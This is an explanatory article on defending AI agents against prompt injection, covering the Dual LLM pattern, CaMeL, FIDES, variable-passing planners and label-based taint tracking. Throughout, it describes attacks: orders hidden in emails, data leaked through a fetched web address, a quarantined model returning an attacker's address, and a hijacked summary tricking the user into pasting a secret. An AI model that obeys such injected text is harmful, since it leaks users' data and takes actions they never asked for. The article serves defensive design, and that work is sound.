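# How Agents Isolated from Data Come to Need It: Usefulness and the Widening of Access

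## Why some agents are kept from seeing data

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can search a mailbox, book a flight or edit a file as well as write text. The model usually reads whatever the tools return, but some designers keep the planner, the model that decides which tools to call and in what order, from reading the emails, files and web pages it acts on. They use this separation, called isolation, for two reasons. Anyone who can send an email can put instructions for the agent in it, and when the model runs on another company's computers, whatever it reads goes to an outside party. But many everyday requests depend on what the hidden text contains, so an isolated planner fails them unless its designers let through some of the text or some fact about it.

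### The agent loop

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) defines an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function with a name and some blanks to fill in, such as "read the newest N emails" or "create a calendar event". The model can only write text in a set format that names the tool and fills in the blanks, and the program around the model decides whether to run the tool.

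*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent loop as a growing list of messages. The list starts with the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. The program sends the list to the model. If the model returns a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the tool result to the end of the list, and sends the whole list to the model again. The loop stops when the model returns ordinary text instead of a tool call.

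An example adapted from one of their tasks is the request "Read my last three emails; if one asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar." On the first pass, the model has only the request and a description of the tools, and it calls the email tool. The program fetches three emails and adds their full text to the list. If one email proposes a meeting on Friday at 3 pm with Alice and Charlie, the model reads it on the second pass and calls the calendar tool with that day, time and those names. On the third pass, it reports that the meeting is in the calendar. If none of the emails asks for a meeting, the model stops after reading them.

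So from the second pass onward, the agent's choices rest partly on text that other people wrote.

### Prompt injection and the three conditions for data theft

The program marks each message with its origin, but the marks are only more text. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that "everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", the word fragments that a model processes. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) likewise write in *AgentDojo* that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. If an email contains a sentence phrased as an order, the model may carry it out as though the user had given it.

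This is called prompt injection, a term Willison coined in 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Willison's example is a friendly email asking the assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages to a stranger and then delete them. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has since found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human recipient and an AI assistant.

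Developers train models to ignore malicious instructions in the data they read, and the training helps a good deal. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives a success rate of roughly 0.1% for single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, rising to 5–6% when the attacker gets a hundred tries and adapts between them. Attackers who can email an agent can usually make that many attempts. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, adds that benchmarks of known attacks cannot show that no attack succeeds, and cites work by Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences. Isolation is attractive because it does not depend on the planner resisting malicious instructions. In the Dual LLM pattern, proposed by Willison in 2023, a second model without tools reads the data, so those instructions never reach the planner.

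An agent that obeys a stranger does not necessarily give the stranger any data. Willison names three conditions that together make theft possible:

- the agent has access to private data;
- the agent takes in untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control;
- the agent has some way to send information out.

A single email account can meet all three conditions, since it holds private messages, accepts mail from anyone and can send replies. Data often leaves by a less obvious route than an email. Dongol describes an agent that has looked up its owner's account number and is then asked to summarise a message. The message contains an order to fetch a web page whose address ends in that number. The agent fetches the page, and the attacker reads the number from the request. The agent had a tool for fetching web pages even though its task didn't require one.

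Willison lists attacks of this type on Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT, Slack, GitHub Copilot Chat and about a dozen other products, and notes that the vendors usually responded by blocking the route by which the data left. That is a sensible repair, because removing any one of the three conditions prevents theft. Dongol has a computer-checked proof for one version of it. In that version, once the agent first reads untrusted text, the program permanently withdraws every tool that an injected order could call. The proof shows that the injection then leaks nothing that the task itself would not have disclosed. It assumes, among other things, that each injected order triggers a single tool call. The repair also makes the agent less useful, because an agent that loses its "send" tool when it opens the mailbox cannot answer the mail.

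### Two aims that are easy to confuse

An attack can harm an agent's user without stealing data, for example by making the agent pay the wrong account. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, surveyed 37 papers on attacks and found that 30 covered attacks meant to make the system do or conclude the wrong thing, while four covered attacks meant to extract data.

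Isolation therefore has two aims. Integrity isolation keeps untrusted content from influencing the planner's decisions, and confidentiality isolation keeps private content from a model or recipient not entitled to it. The two apply to different data. Costa and colleagues give the example of a company database, which is confidential but trusted, and web pages, which are public but untrusted. A planner that read only trusted text would be safe from strangers' instructions but could still read confidential data, such as the company's salaries.

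*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP, a system for personal assistants that achieves confidentiality without integrity. The user refers to private items by name ("my date of birth") and never types the values. The model writes a plan using those names, and a separate program fills in the values as it runs the plan. Before sending a value to any outside party, including the company that hosts the model, the program checks whether the user has allowed that party to have it, and asks the user if there is no answer on record. Even an attacker in full control of the model learns only what the user has agreed to disclose.

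Yet Stanley and colleagues note that GAAP does not guarantee integrity. An injected instruction can still change what the agent does, as long as it causes no forbidden disclosure. For example, it could make a booking agent book the wrong flight, using passport details that the user had already cleared for that airline. Costa and colleagues likewise observe that confidentiality rules alone limit the damage an injection can do but do not prevent the injection.

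Researchers have mostly tested the integrity side. The standard test is AgentDojo (Debenedetti and colleagues), which has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace (40 tasks), Slack (21), travel booking (20) and banking (16). It pairs these tasks with attackers' goals, such as emailing out a security code or sending money to the attacker, to make 629 security cases. Ordinary program code checks whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's. An agent's task completion rate is the share of user tasks it finishes correctly.

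Some of those attackers' goals are to leak data, so AgentDojo does test one part of confidentiality, which is whether an injection can make the agent disclose something. It is of little use for studying other disclosures, such as an agent's honest mistake or the model provider seeing the data. Stanley and colleagues could not use it to measure privacy because its requests contain private data in plain text and it does not specify who may receive which information.

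The designs also favour integrity over confidentiality. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, all 41 defences protect integrity, but only 17 also protect confidentiality. The imbalance is smaller among defences that constrain an agent's actions as it runs, the group that includes the isolating designs, where 15 of 16 protect both. But a design can protect confidentiality without hiding private data from the planner. When Costa and colleagues ran their own system on AgentDojo, each piece of data had a label recording how far to trust it and who may read it, but they hid data from the planner only if the label marked it as untrusted. The planner could still see private text that was trusted, and the system relied on checking outgoing calls to stop leaks. Good results on AgentDojo are therefore much stronger evidence that a planner is hard to hijack than that it sees little data.

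### Usefulness pressure

Hiding all data from an agent would keep it from doing some useful work. Dongol argues that a useful agent lets untrusted content influence what it does and may disclose its user's data by design. Dongol's example is an assistant whose job is to answer emailed meeting requests with its owner's free hours, no matter who asks. Because its replies depend on the calendar, the assistant fails noninterference, a strict computer security standard under which nothing an outsider observes may depend on secret data.

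A program that refuses every tool call would pass Dongol's own, more lenient security test, so Dongol wants task completion checked separately. A security score alone gives a designer no reason to show the planner any data. Usefulness pressure is the push to show an isolated planner more data because the planner fails tasks without that data.

There is decent evidence that the failures are common. Wang and colleagues judged that 34 of the 41 defences they surveyed could not handle tasks that require the agent to act on what it finds along the way, such as following the setup instructions in a project's README file. They classified the defences from the papers and did not measure failure rates. The survey also covers defences of every kind, including filters that hide nothing from the planner unless they detect an attack, so it is better evidence of a widespread limitation than of how much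 isolation in particular limits agents.

An agent may need data that its planner never has to read. Anthropic writes that without access to a user's files, command line and network, "coding agents have limited usefulness", and Stanley and colleagues write that the tasks of personal assistants "unavoidably require" private data. Both are probably right, but neither statement shows that the planner must see the data. Checking in for a flight requires a date of birth, for example, but in GAAP the program can supply it while the model handles only the name of the item. The planner needs to read the data when its content determines the next action. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-dependent, and they classified AgentDojo's tasks by hand, placing 20 of the 97 in this group, 16 of them in banking and Slack. Wang and colleagues criticise existing benchmarks, including AgentDojo, for consisting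 mainly of tasks that the user's prompt fully specifies, which favours defences that work by shutting content out. If they are right about real workloads, the pressure to let planners read data is stronger outside the laboratory than AgentDojo scores suggest.

When a planner keeps failing, its designer is under pressure to show it more data, but can instead hand the decision to a person, restrict the agent to tasks it can plan in advance, or accept the failures.

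### What a blind planner cannot know

The email request is a small example of a data-dependent task. Suppose the planner receives the request "Read my last three emails; if one asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar" and the list of available tools, but none of the tools' output. It can plan the first step, which is the same whatever the mailbox contains. But it can't determine whether to call the calendar tool next or stop, because that depends on whether any of the emails contains a meeting request. Either choice would be wrong for some mailboxes. A more capable model would have the same problem, because the missing fact isn't in its input.

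The planner also does not know the day, the hour or who is invited. It cannot tell whether two of the emails propose different meetings, or whether one says only "some time next week" and the agent needs to ask the sender for a specific time. Only some of this missing information affects the plan. The hour is needed for the calendar entry, but the planner would choose the same tool for 3 pm as for 4 pm. Whether there is a meeting request at all does change what the agent should do, and in the simplest version of the task, a yes or no to that question is enough.

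Even that one answer may come from a stranger, because the user has asked for an agent that adds an event to the calendar when an email proposes one, and anyone with the user's address can send such an email. Strict integrity isolation would forbid the influence that the user requested.

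## Hiding tool results from the planner, and the tasks this rules out

Two designs that keep a planner from reading tool results, CaMeL from Google DeepMind and FIDES from Microsoft, build on an April 2023 blog post, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. In it, Willison (2023) asked what kind of assistant developers could safely build if nobody found a way to make language models ignore injected instructions. He proposed splitting the assistant into two language models with an ordinary program between them.

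### The Dual LLM pattern

The planner, which Willison calls the privileged model, takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer should expect that it might "go rogue at any moment". A program called the controller runs the tools, passes text to both models and stores each tool result under a variable name, such as `$VAR1`, which the planner can use to pass the result on without reading it.

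Willison's example is a request to summarise the user's latest email:

1. The controller passes the request to the planner.
2. The planner asks for the latest email and names the result `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores its text under that name, without showing the text to the planner.
4. The planner asks for a summary of `$VAR1` from the quarantined model.
5. The controller replaces the name with the email's text and sends it to the quarantined model, which writes a summary.
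6. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the planner only that it is ready.
7. The planner writes a reply that consists of a short introduction and the name `$VAR2`.
8. The controller puts the summary in place of the name and displays the reply to the user.

Suppose the email contains an order to delete the whole mailbox. The quarantined model reads the order and may well follow it, but it has no tool for deleting anything. The planner may have such a tool, but it never reads the order. The attacker can therefore change the wording of the summary but none of the agent's other actions.

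This protection fails if the controller ever passes the quarantined model's free text to the planner, because a model that has read an injection can repeat it in its output. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model only has to assign a text to one of a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that this exception lets the original pattern complete some data-dependent tasks. Without it, the planner sees only the names.

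### Variable passing as an algorithm

Costa and colleagues turned the hiding of results into an algorithm, which they call the variable-passing planner. Simplified, it looks like this:

```
history = [the user's request]
memory  = {}                         # never shown to the model

repeat:
    reply = model(history, tools)
    if reply is ordinary text:
        return reply
    if reply is a tool call f(args):
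        replace each variable name in args with its value from memory
        result = f(args)
        x = a new variable name
        memory[x] = result
        add the call, as the model wrote it, and the name x to history
```

An ordinary agent loop would add `result` to the history in the last line, and the model would read it on the next pass. Here the model gets only the variable name `x`, which it can write into a later tool call. The program looks up the value after the model has chosen the tool. The program can restrict what the model writes, token by token, to variables that exist, to keep the model from inventing names.

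Costa and colleagues add a quarantined model as an extra tool, `query_llm`, rather than building it into the algorithm. The tool takes a question and some variables, and its answer goes into a new variable, like any other tool result.

Costa and colleagues tested the version without `query_llm` on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the planner. With no other checks on the agent's actions, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary planner and none against the variable-passing one. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted 12 against the variable-passing planner, but they examined those runs by hand and judged that none was a real injection. Zero is the expected result, because no model in that version reads the attackers' text.

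The planner can still use the structure of a result when its text is hidden. In the version tested, the program replaced each untrusted field with its own variable but left the structure of the result visible. One task was to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. The planner requested the channels and got variables in place of their names. It then requested the messages in each channel, and one of the lists came back empty. It added Alice to that channel without having read the channel's name or any messages.

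The planner solved the task by counting, and the count came from the hidden data. People who can post in those channels can change the count, which gives them some influence over where Alice ends up. That seems harmless in this case, but it means that a planner that sees only variable names can still learn something about the data.

### The flaw that CaMeL fixes

The Dual LLM pattern protects the choice of tools better than it protects the arguments passed to them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a flaw in the 2023 pattern that he learned of from the Google DeepMind paper on CaMeL. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document Bob requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The planner can work out every step from the request: find the notes,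 extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it. The quarantined model does the two extractions because only it may read the notes.

If an attacker has planted an instruction in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The planner receives a variable in either case, and has the controller send the document to whatever address the variable holds. The document then goes to the attacker, even though the tool calls are the ones the user wanted, in the right order.

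Security researchers distinguish control flow, the choice and order of actions, from data flow, the movement of values from one action to the next. The Dual LLM pattern protects control flow. The damage an attacker can do through data flow depends on which values come from text hidden from the planner. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks the agent to send today's schedule to a boss, John Doe. The planner takes John's address from a trusted source, so an injection in the calendar cannot redirect the email, but it can still rewrite the email's text.

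CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", keeps the two models and changes two things. First, the planner writes the whole task as a program, in a restricted version of the programming language Python, before the agent reads any data. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program that carries out code step by step, then runs it. A simplified plan for Bob's document might be:

```
notes    = find_file("meeting notes")
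address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
title    = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
document = get_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Second, the interpreter tracks where each value came from by attaching tags, called capabilities, to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these tags as recording the value's sources and who may read it. The interpreter extracted `address` from `notes`, so `address` carries a tag recording `notes` as its source. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy, a short Python function that checks the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

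A policy for Bob's document could require the agent to ask the user before sending email to anyone the user doesn't already trust. The injection in the notes still makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address as `address`. But the user doesn't already trust that recipient, so the interpreter can ask the user before it sends anything.

But Bob's real address comes from the same notes and carries the same tags, so unless Bob is already a trusted contact, the user will get the same question even when there is no attack.

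CaMeL and the variable-passing planner also differ in how often they call the model. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) compares CaMeL with FIDES, a variable-passing planner that labels its data. CaMeL's planner writes the complete plan at the start, while FIDES's planner produces one step at a time from a history with the hidden values removed. CaMeL's plans are fairly short, at least on simple tasks. For AgentDojo, they averaged 52 lines of code and about five tool calls.

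A complete program can be checked before it runs. CaMeL, however, checks its policies only when the program reaches each tool call, and Nikolaou and colleagues object that a long plan can therefore fail at the end. They imagine an agent that investigates a security alert and then disconnects the affected computer from the network, under a policy that a response team must first approve any disconnection. If the planner left out the approval step, the agent completes the whole investigation before the interpreter refuses the disconnection. Their own system checks the plan in advance and sends it back to the planner for repair. Such checks are feasible partly because CaMeL's restricted Python leaves out constructs that make a program hard to analyse, such as open-ended loops.

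The split may also help with confidentiality. Willison points out that the planner has to be a capable model, probably one in the cloud, but that a smaller model may be enough to extract an address from a page of notes. If the quarantined model runs on the user's own machine, the company that hosts the planner receives the request but not the notes.

### Data independence and realizability

In Bob's case, the planner knew every step in advance and lacked only the values. Other tasks are harder because the steps depend on the data. Costa and colleagues define this difference precisely.

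They describe a task as a triple, $t = (q, T, D)$. Here $q$ is the user's request, $T$ is the list of tools, and $D$ is the set of all the states that the data might be in when the agent starts. For the email assistant, each $d$ in $D$ is one possible mailbox and calendar. They write $[\![t]\!](d)$ for the set of action sequences that solve the task when the data are in state $d$. Each sequence consists of tool calls and ends with a reply to the user. (The agent also consults the model between actions, but those steps don't affect whether it has solved the task, so the definition leaves them out.)

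A task is data independent if at least one sequence belongs to all of these sets:

$$\bigcap_{d \in D} [\![t]\!](d) \neq \varnothing$$

A task is data dependent if no single sequence of calls, with a single final reply, solves it whatever the data turn out to be.

The second definition concerns the agent. Let $P$ be the program that decides what the model gets to see, and $M$ the model. Let $\mathrm{Loop}_{P,M}(q,d)$ be the sequence of actions that the two produce together for request $q$ on data $d$. They realize the task if

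$$\mathrm{Loop}_{P,M}(q,d) \in [\![t]\!](d) \quad \text{for every } d \in D$$

To realize a task, an agent must solve it for every possible state of the data, not just for the user's mailbox as it is today.

Data independence depends only on the task, while realizability also depends on the agent. A planner that sees only variable names can realize only data-independent tasks, and it may fail at some of those, for example by mixing up its variables.

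For the first definition to work as intended, "send the contents of `#emails`" has to count as the same call whatever `#emails` contains. Forwarding an email means sending a different text for each mailbox, so if the text counted as part of the call, no two mailboxes would share a solution and almost no task would be data independent.

Whether a task is data independent also depends on which tools are in $T$. A summary is different for every mailbox, so a planner that cannot read the emails cannot write one. If $T$ includes a quarantined model, the planner can request a summary with the same call whatever the emails contain, and the task becomes data independent. In Costa and colleagues' classification of AgentDojo, 26 tasks need only variable passing, another 51 are data independent if a quarantined model is available, and the remaining 20 are data dependent. The quarantined model therefore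 makes more than half of the benchmark possible for an isolated planner, at least in principle.

### Three email tasks

Costa and colleagues work through three requests to an office assistant that can read emails, send Slack messages and create calendar events. They judge each solution by an informal rule that a tool call is safe if the model chose it based only on trusted inputs. The variable names below are simplified.

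In the first task, the user wants the top three emails in the mailbox forwarded to a colleague on Slack. Two calls are enough:

```
read_emails(number=3)                          -> #emails
send_message(to=colleague, message=#emails)
```

An ordinary planner would make the same two calls, but it would break the rule by choosing the second after reading three emails from other people, any of which might contain instructions to do something else. The variable-passing planner has seen only the user's request and the name `#emails` when it chooses the second call, so an injection cannot affect the choice.

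The second task is to summarise the three emails and send the summary. The planner cannot do this by passing variables alone, because something has to read the emails. If the planner opened `#emails` itself, it would choose the next call under the influence of untrusted text, as an ordinary planner does. With the quarantined model it doesn't need to:

```
read_emails(number=3)                          -> #emails
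query_llm("Summarise these emails", #emails)   -> #summary
send_message(to=colleague, message=#summary)
```

The calls follow the rule, but the summary may still be wrong. Costa and colleagues mention an email that instructs the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. They suggest that a stricter rule, which also requires a call's arguments to be trusted, would prevent this. It would, but a summary of untrusted emails is always untrusted, so the rule would block every accurate summary of them too.

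The third task is the earlier example, in which the agent creates a calendar event only if one of the emails asks for a meeting. The planner begins as before:

```
read_emails(number=3)                                    -> #emails
query_llm("Does any email ask for a meeting?", #emails)  -> #answer
```

The quarantined model has read the emails and may have answered correctly, but its answer is stored in `#answer`, and the planner sees only the variable's name. The planner could query the model again and get the day, time and guests in a variable called `#event`, but it still couldn't tell whether to create the event. In their tests, Costa and colleagues instructed the variable-passing planner to report at such a point that it needed to inspect the data, and then halt.

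Even with the quarantined model, the planner's input still lacks the deciding fact. After the two calls above, the planner's history is identical for a mailbox $d_1$ with a meeting request and a mailbox $d_2$ without one, so any model, however capable, will do the same thing for both.

Randomness does not help. Suppose the model creates an event with probability $p$. Its input is the same for both mailboxes, so $p$ is too. It succeeds with probability at most $p$ for $d_1$ and at most $1 - p$ for $d_2$, and these cannot both be above one half. A more capable model may have a better $p$, perhaps one that reflects the fact that most emails don't propose meetings, but it still cannot realize the task.

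In the experiments, the variable-passing planner completed a fair number of tasks that it should not have been able to do, and Costa and colleagues found several explanations. Sometimes AgentDojo's check was too lenient, and sometimes the correct behaviour was to do nothing. In other cases the planner guessed correctly. It recommended the right hotel without having seen any ratings. When the user asked about the price of a new year's gift, it picked the only payment dated 1 January, though the payment's description was hidden. AgentDojo runs each task on one prepared set of data, so a lucky guess counts as a success. It would not count under the definition of realizability, because the same guess fails on other data.

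When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, the variable-passing planner completed fewer tasks in all four settings. In travel booking, its completion rate fell from 43% to 2%. They classify every travel task as impossible with variable passing alone, so 2% is close to the expected rate of zero, and most of the 43% must have come from guesses and lenient scoring. They do not explain the drop, and they even describe o1's results on such tasks as good, which is hard to reconcile with the figures. My best guess is that o1 followed the instruction to halt more faithfully than GPT-4o did.

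The argument shows that the model cannot make the decision. Another part of the system still can. If the calendar tool did nothing when it received an empty form, the planner could send it `#event` every time, and the third task would become data independent. CaMeL gets the same effect with an `if` in the plan:

```
emails = read_emails(3)
asked  = ask_quarantined("Does any email ask for a meeting?", emails)
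if asked:
    event = ask_quarantined("Extract the day, time and guests", emails)
    create_event(event)
```

The interpreter reads the value of `asked` and either runs the last two lines or skips them. The planner wrote both outcomes into the program and doesn't need to know which one occurred. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines a control-flow plan as a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools run, and in what order, based on the results that come back. An agent has control-flow integrity if it follows such a plan and the plan is based only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can then determine which of the planner's branches runs, but cannot add a new one.

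In CaMeL, the planner finishes writing the program before any tool results exist, so the results cannot change its text, though they can affect which path the interpreter takes through it. Kolluri and colleagues write that the plan cannot depend on tool results, which is true only if "the plan" means the text of the program.

With the `if`, a stranger's email determines whether the agent creates an event, and the tags may not record that influence. Dongol shows that tags that follow values from one variable to the next are not always enough when a plan branches, because the choice of branch can itself carry information. CaMeL's strict mode also tags whatever depends on that choice.

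An `if` works only for cases that the planner can foresee. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The list might include paying a bill, booking a table or writing to the landlord, and the planner would need a branch for each before seeing the list. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks likewise require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Foerster and colleagues call this a "fundamental limitation" of keeping planning and data strictly apart. To complete such a task, some model has to read the instructions and choose tools based on them, which the isolation is meant to prevent.

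### Willison's reservations

Willison's 2023 post on the Dual LLM pattern has a section headed "This solution is pretty bad". He expected the pattern to make assistants considerably more complicated to build and less pleasant to use. The complexity worried him more, because each new feature gives developers another chance to pass untrusted text to the planner by mistake, and one such mistake undoes the protection.

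Willison also saw that the pattern does little to protect the user. The controller has to show the user the quarantined model's output, which an attacker may have dictated. In his example, the hijacked model encodes the user's private data as a string of meaningless-looking characters and tells the user to paste it into a website to get a funny picture of a monkey. Pasting it leaks the data without any tool call for the controller to block. The planner also trusts everything in the user's request, so an injection that the user copies from a web page and pastes there reaches the planner directly.

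Willison thought the obvious alternative, asking the user to approve every risky action, would work badly, since people use an assistant to avoid tedious work and soon learn to click "OK" without reading. CaMeL still asks the user for approval in some cases, when a policy cannot settle the matter. Someone also has to write the policies. In his account of CaMeL, Willison says this makes him "deeply nervous" because, after two decades of work on application security, he still has trouble with the permission system of Amazon's cloud service. He hopes that well-chosen default policies and a clear interface will spare users most of the effort.

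Even so, he considers CaMeL the first credible defence against prompt injection, because its guarantees do not depend on another model to recognise attacks. He thinks a filter that catches 99% of attacks is not good enough, because attackers can keep trying until they find one that it misses.

Some researchers openly accept the loss of usefulness. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend six designs, including the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL's approach, that deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and would rather build agents for narrower jobs. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, finds this realistic but calls it "not a popular trade-off". Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, object instead that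 CaMeL and FIDES hard-code the split between the two models. They propose a programming language in which each program specifies when to isolate a model.

Willison has more recently favoured a different remedy for data theft. In June 2026, he wrote that of the three conditions that make theft possible, the agent's ability to send data out is the easiest to restrict without making the system far less useful. Restricting it leaves the planner free to read the user's data. In August 2026, more than three years after he proposed the Dual LLM pattern, he was still looking for "a productive way to run agents" that have no access to data or tools they could use to do harm.

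## Labels and taint tracking: how reading data limits later actions

A designer who lets the planner read its user's mail can still restrict what the agent does afterwards, if the program around the model records what the model has read. In taint tracking, the program labels each piece of data with who may read it and how far to trust it, and passes the labels on to everything the agent derives from that data. CaMeL's tags are one form of taint tracking. FIDES also labels the conversation that its planner rereads before each step.

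### How labels combine

When an agent summarises two documents, the program has to give the summary a label. Costa and colleagues show how with sets of people. Suppose that A, B and C may read one document, and that B, C and D may read the other. The summary could reveal something from either document, so only people who may read both should get it:

$$\{A,B,C\} \cap \{B,C,D\} = \{B,C\}$$

Trust combines differently. Suppose the same sets list the people who could have edited each document. Any of the four might have planted a sentence that ended up in the summary, so its possible writers are everyone in either set:

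$$\{A,B,C\} \cup \{B,C,D\} = \{A,B,C,D\}$$

A label becomes more restrictive when it loses readers or gains writers, because the summary can go to fewer people and more people might have tampered with it.

Labels of this kind form a lattice, a structure that Dorothy Denning applied to secure information flow in 1976. In this lattice, $\ell_1 \sqsubseteq \ell_2$ means that $\ell_2$ is at least as restrictive as $\ell_1$. Any two labels have a join, written $\ell_1 \sqcup \ell_2$, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Its reader set is the intersection of the two labels' reader sets, and its writer set is the union of their writer sets.

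Many systems need only two levels of trust and two of secrecy, which give four labels. The least restrictive is (trusted, public) and the most restrictive is (untrusted, private). A company database is (trusted, private) and a web page is (untrusted, public). Neither label is more restrictive than the other. An answer that draws on both sources gets their join, (untrusted, private).

Someone has to supply the original labels. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) points out that company mail servers already mark outside email and that office software lets firms classify documents. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, though somebody may have forwarded it more widely. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests trusting an email's sender field, because it has a strict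 format, but not its subject or body.

Siddiqui and colleagues propose giving unlabelled data the most restrictive label, which blocks more work. Zhong and colleagues treat such data as trusted and public, so an attack can get through wherever a developer forgot a label. A wrong label can also let an attack through. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tests, a text that counted as the user's own, and therefore as trusted, contained a possible injection that their system did not track.

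### The taint-tracking loop

Taint tracking adds one thing to the agent loop, a label for the whole context, meaning everything the model will read on its next pass. A simplified version of Costa and colleagues' loop for an ordinary planner, which sees every tool result, looks like this:

```
context = [the user's request]
label   = (trusted, public)

repeat:
    reply = model(context, tools)        # the reply inherits label
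    if reply is ordinary text:
        return reply
    if reply is a tool call f(args):
        if the policy forbids f(args) under label:
            add a refusal notice to context
        else:
            result = f(args)
            label  = label ⊔ (label of result)
            add the call and the result to context
```

The label of a tool's result is the join of the labels of the data the tool read, the call, and its arguments. Anything the tool writes gets the same label, so the agent cannot make untrusted text trusted by saving it to a file and reading it back.

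Taint tracking works only if the tools keep track of labels too. Zhong and colleagues describe a pair of tools that together lose a label. One sends messages and may handle private data, and the other returns sent messages and marks them as public. If an agent sends its user a private note and then reads its sent messages, the note comes back marked as public.

The policy is the part of the loop that stops anything. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies:

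- **Consequential actions.** The agent may take an action such as paying a bill or changing a password only if the labels on the choice of tool and on all its arguments are trusted.
- **Confidentiality.** The agent may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data. For an email, that means every recipient.

Under the confidentiality policy, an agent working for B could email the summary of the two documents to C but not to D.

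Under the policy on consequential actions, the agent cannot complete a request to put an emailed meeting in the calendar. The context starts out trusted, so the program allows the call that reads the emails. Other people wrote the emails, so the result is untrusted, and after the join the context is untrusted too. The program then blocks the model's call to create the event. It would do so whether the email contained a genuine invitation or an injection, because the label records only where the text came from.

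A system can enforce either policy without the other. If it enforces only the policy on consequential actions, the agent can send private data to someone who is not a permitted reader, but only from a trusted context, so the user probably wanted the disclosure. If it enforces both, data leaves only when trusted text led to the call and every recipient is a permitted reader.

Designers also have to decide which actions count as consequential. Costa and colleagues normally exempt replies to the user. But a reply can also do harm. In Willison's example, a hijacked summary persuades the user to paste a secret into a website. The design in *SPA* (2026) checks each item's label before displaying the item and redacts any that fail.

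### Why one email can block everything after it

The context's label can only become more restrictive. If $\ell_n$ is the label after $n$ results and $r_{n+1}$ is the label of the next result, then

$$\ell_{n+1} = \ell_n \sqcup r_{n+1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ell_0 \sqsubseteq \ell_1 \sqsubseteq \ell_2 \sqsubseteq \cdots$$

The loop never removes anything from the context, so the context's label never comes back down. With only two levels of trust, the first untrusted result makes the context untrusted for the rest of the conversation.

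Suppose a user asks the agent whether a parcel has arrived, and the agent reads an email from the courier. The user then tells the agent to pay the rent and gives the landlord's account number and the amount. The courier's email has nothing to do with the rent, but it was in the context when the model wrote the payment call, so the program refuses the payment.

In ordinary software, a program can trace the code to determine that the payment does not use the email. A program cannot do this for a language model, because any part of the input might affect any part of the output and no readable code shows which parts did. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls passing labels through language models an open problem and concludes that, for now, a system can only assume that the output carries the labels of all the inputs.

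Over-tainting is the spread of restrictive labels to data or actions that don't need them. Security researchers also call it label creep, and they encountered it in ordinary software long before language models. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, with no attack under way, policy checks cut the ordinary planner's task completion rate from 93% to 20%.

Some of those refusals are correct, however. In the banking tasks that have the agent follow instructions from a file, the untrusted file determines the payment, so the policy is meant to refuse it. In one Slack task, by contrast, the user named the channel, but the planner still requested the full list of channels, which brought untrusted text into its context. A better planner would have skipped that call. More precise tracking could also help with needless labels like that one, but not with the banking file.

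### Hiding only what would change the label

FIDES avoids much of this over-tainting by storing tool results in variables, as the variable-passing planner does, but only when it has to. It compares the label of each part of a result with the label of the context:

```
if (label of part) ⊑ (label of context):
    show the part to the planner
else:
    store the part, with its label, in a new variable
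    show the planner only the variable's name
```

The context's label stays the same because nothing with a more restrictive label enters it this way. An email might reach the planner as a verified sender address and a timestamp, with variable names in place of the subject and body. In the rent example, the courier's text would be stored in a variable, so the context would stay trusted and the payment would go through.

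Costa and colleagues say this is as secure as hiding every result. If the labels are right, that follows from the test, because the parts shown to the planner are no more restricted than what it has already read.

Variables also allow more precise policies. When the planner passes a variable to a tool, the hidden value keeps its own label, which can differ from the label on the choice of tool. A policy for sending messages can then require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text. The agent could send a summary of a web page to a colleague, but not to an address that came from the page.

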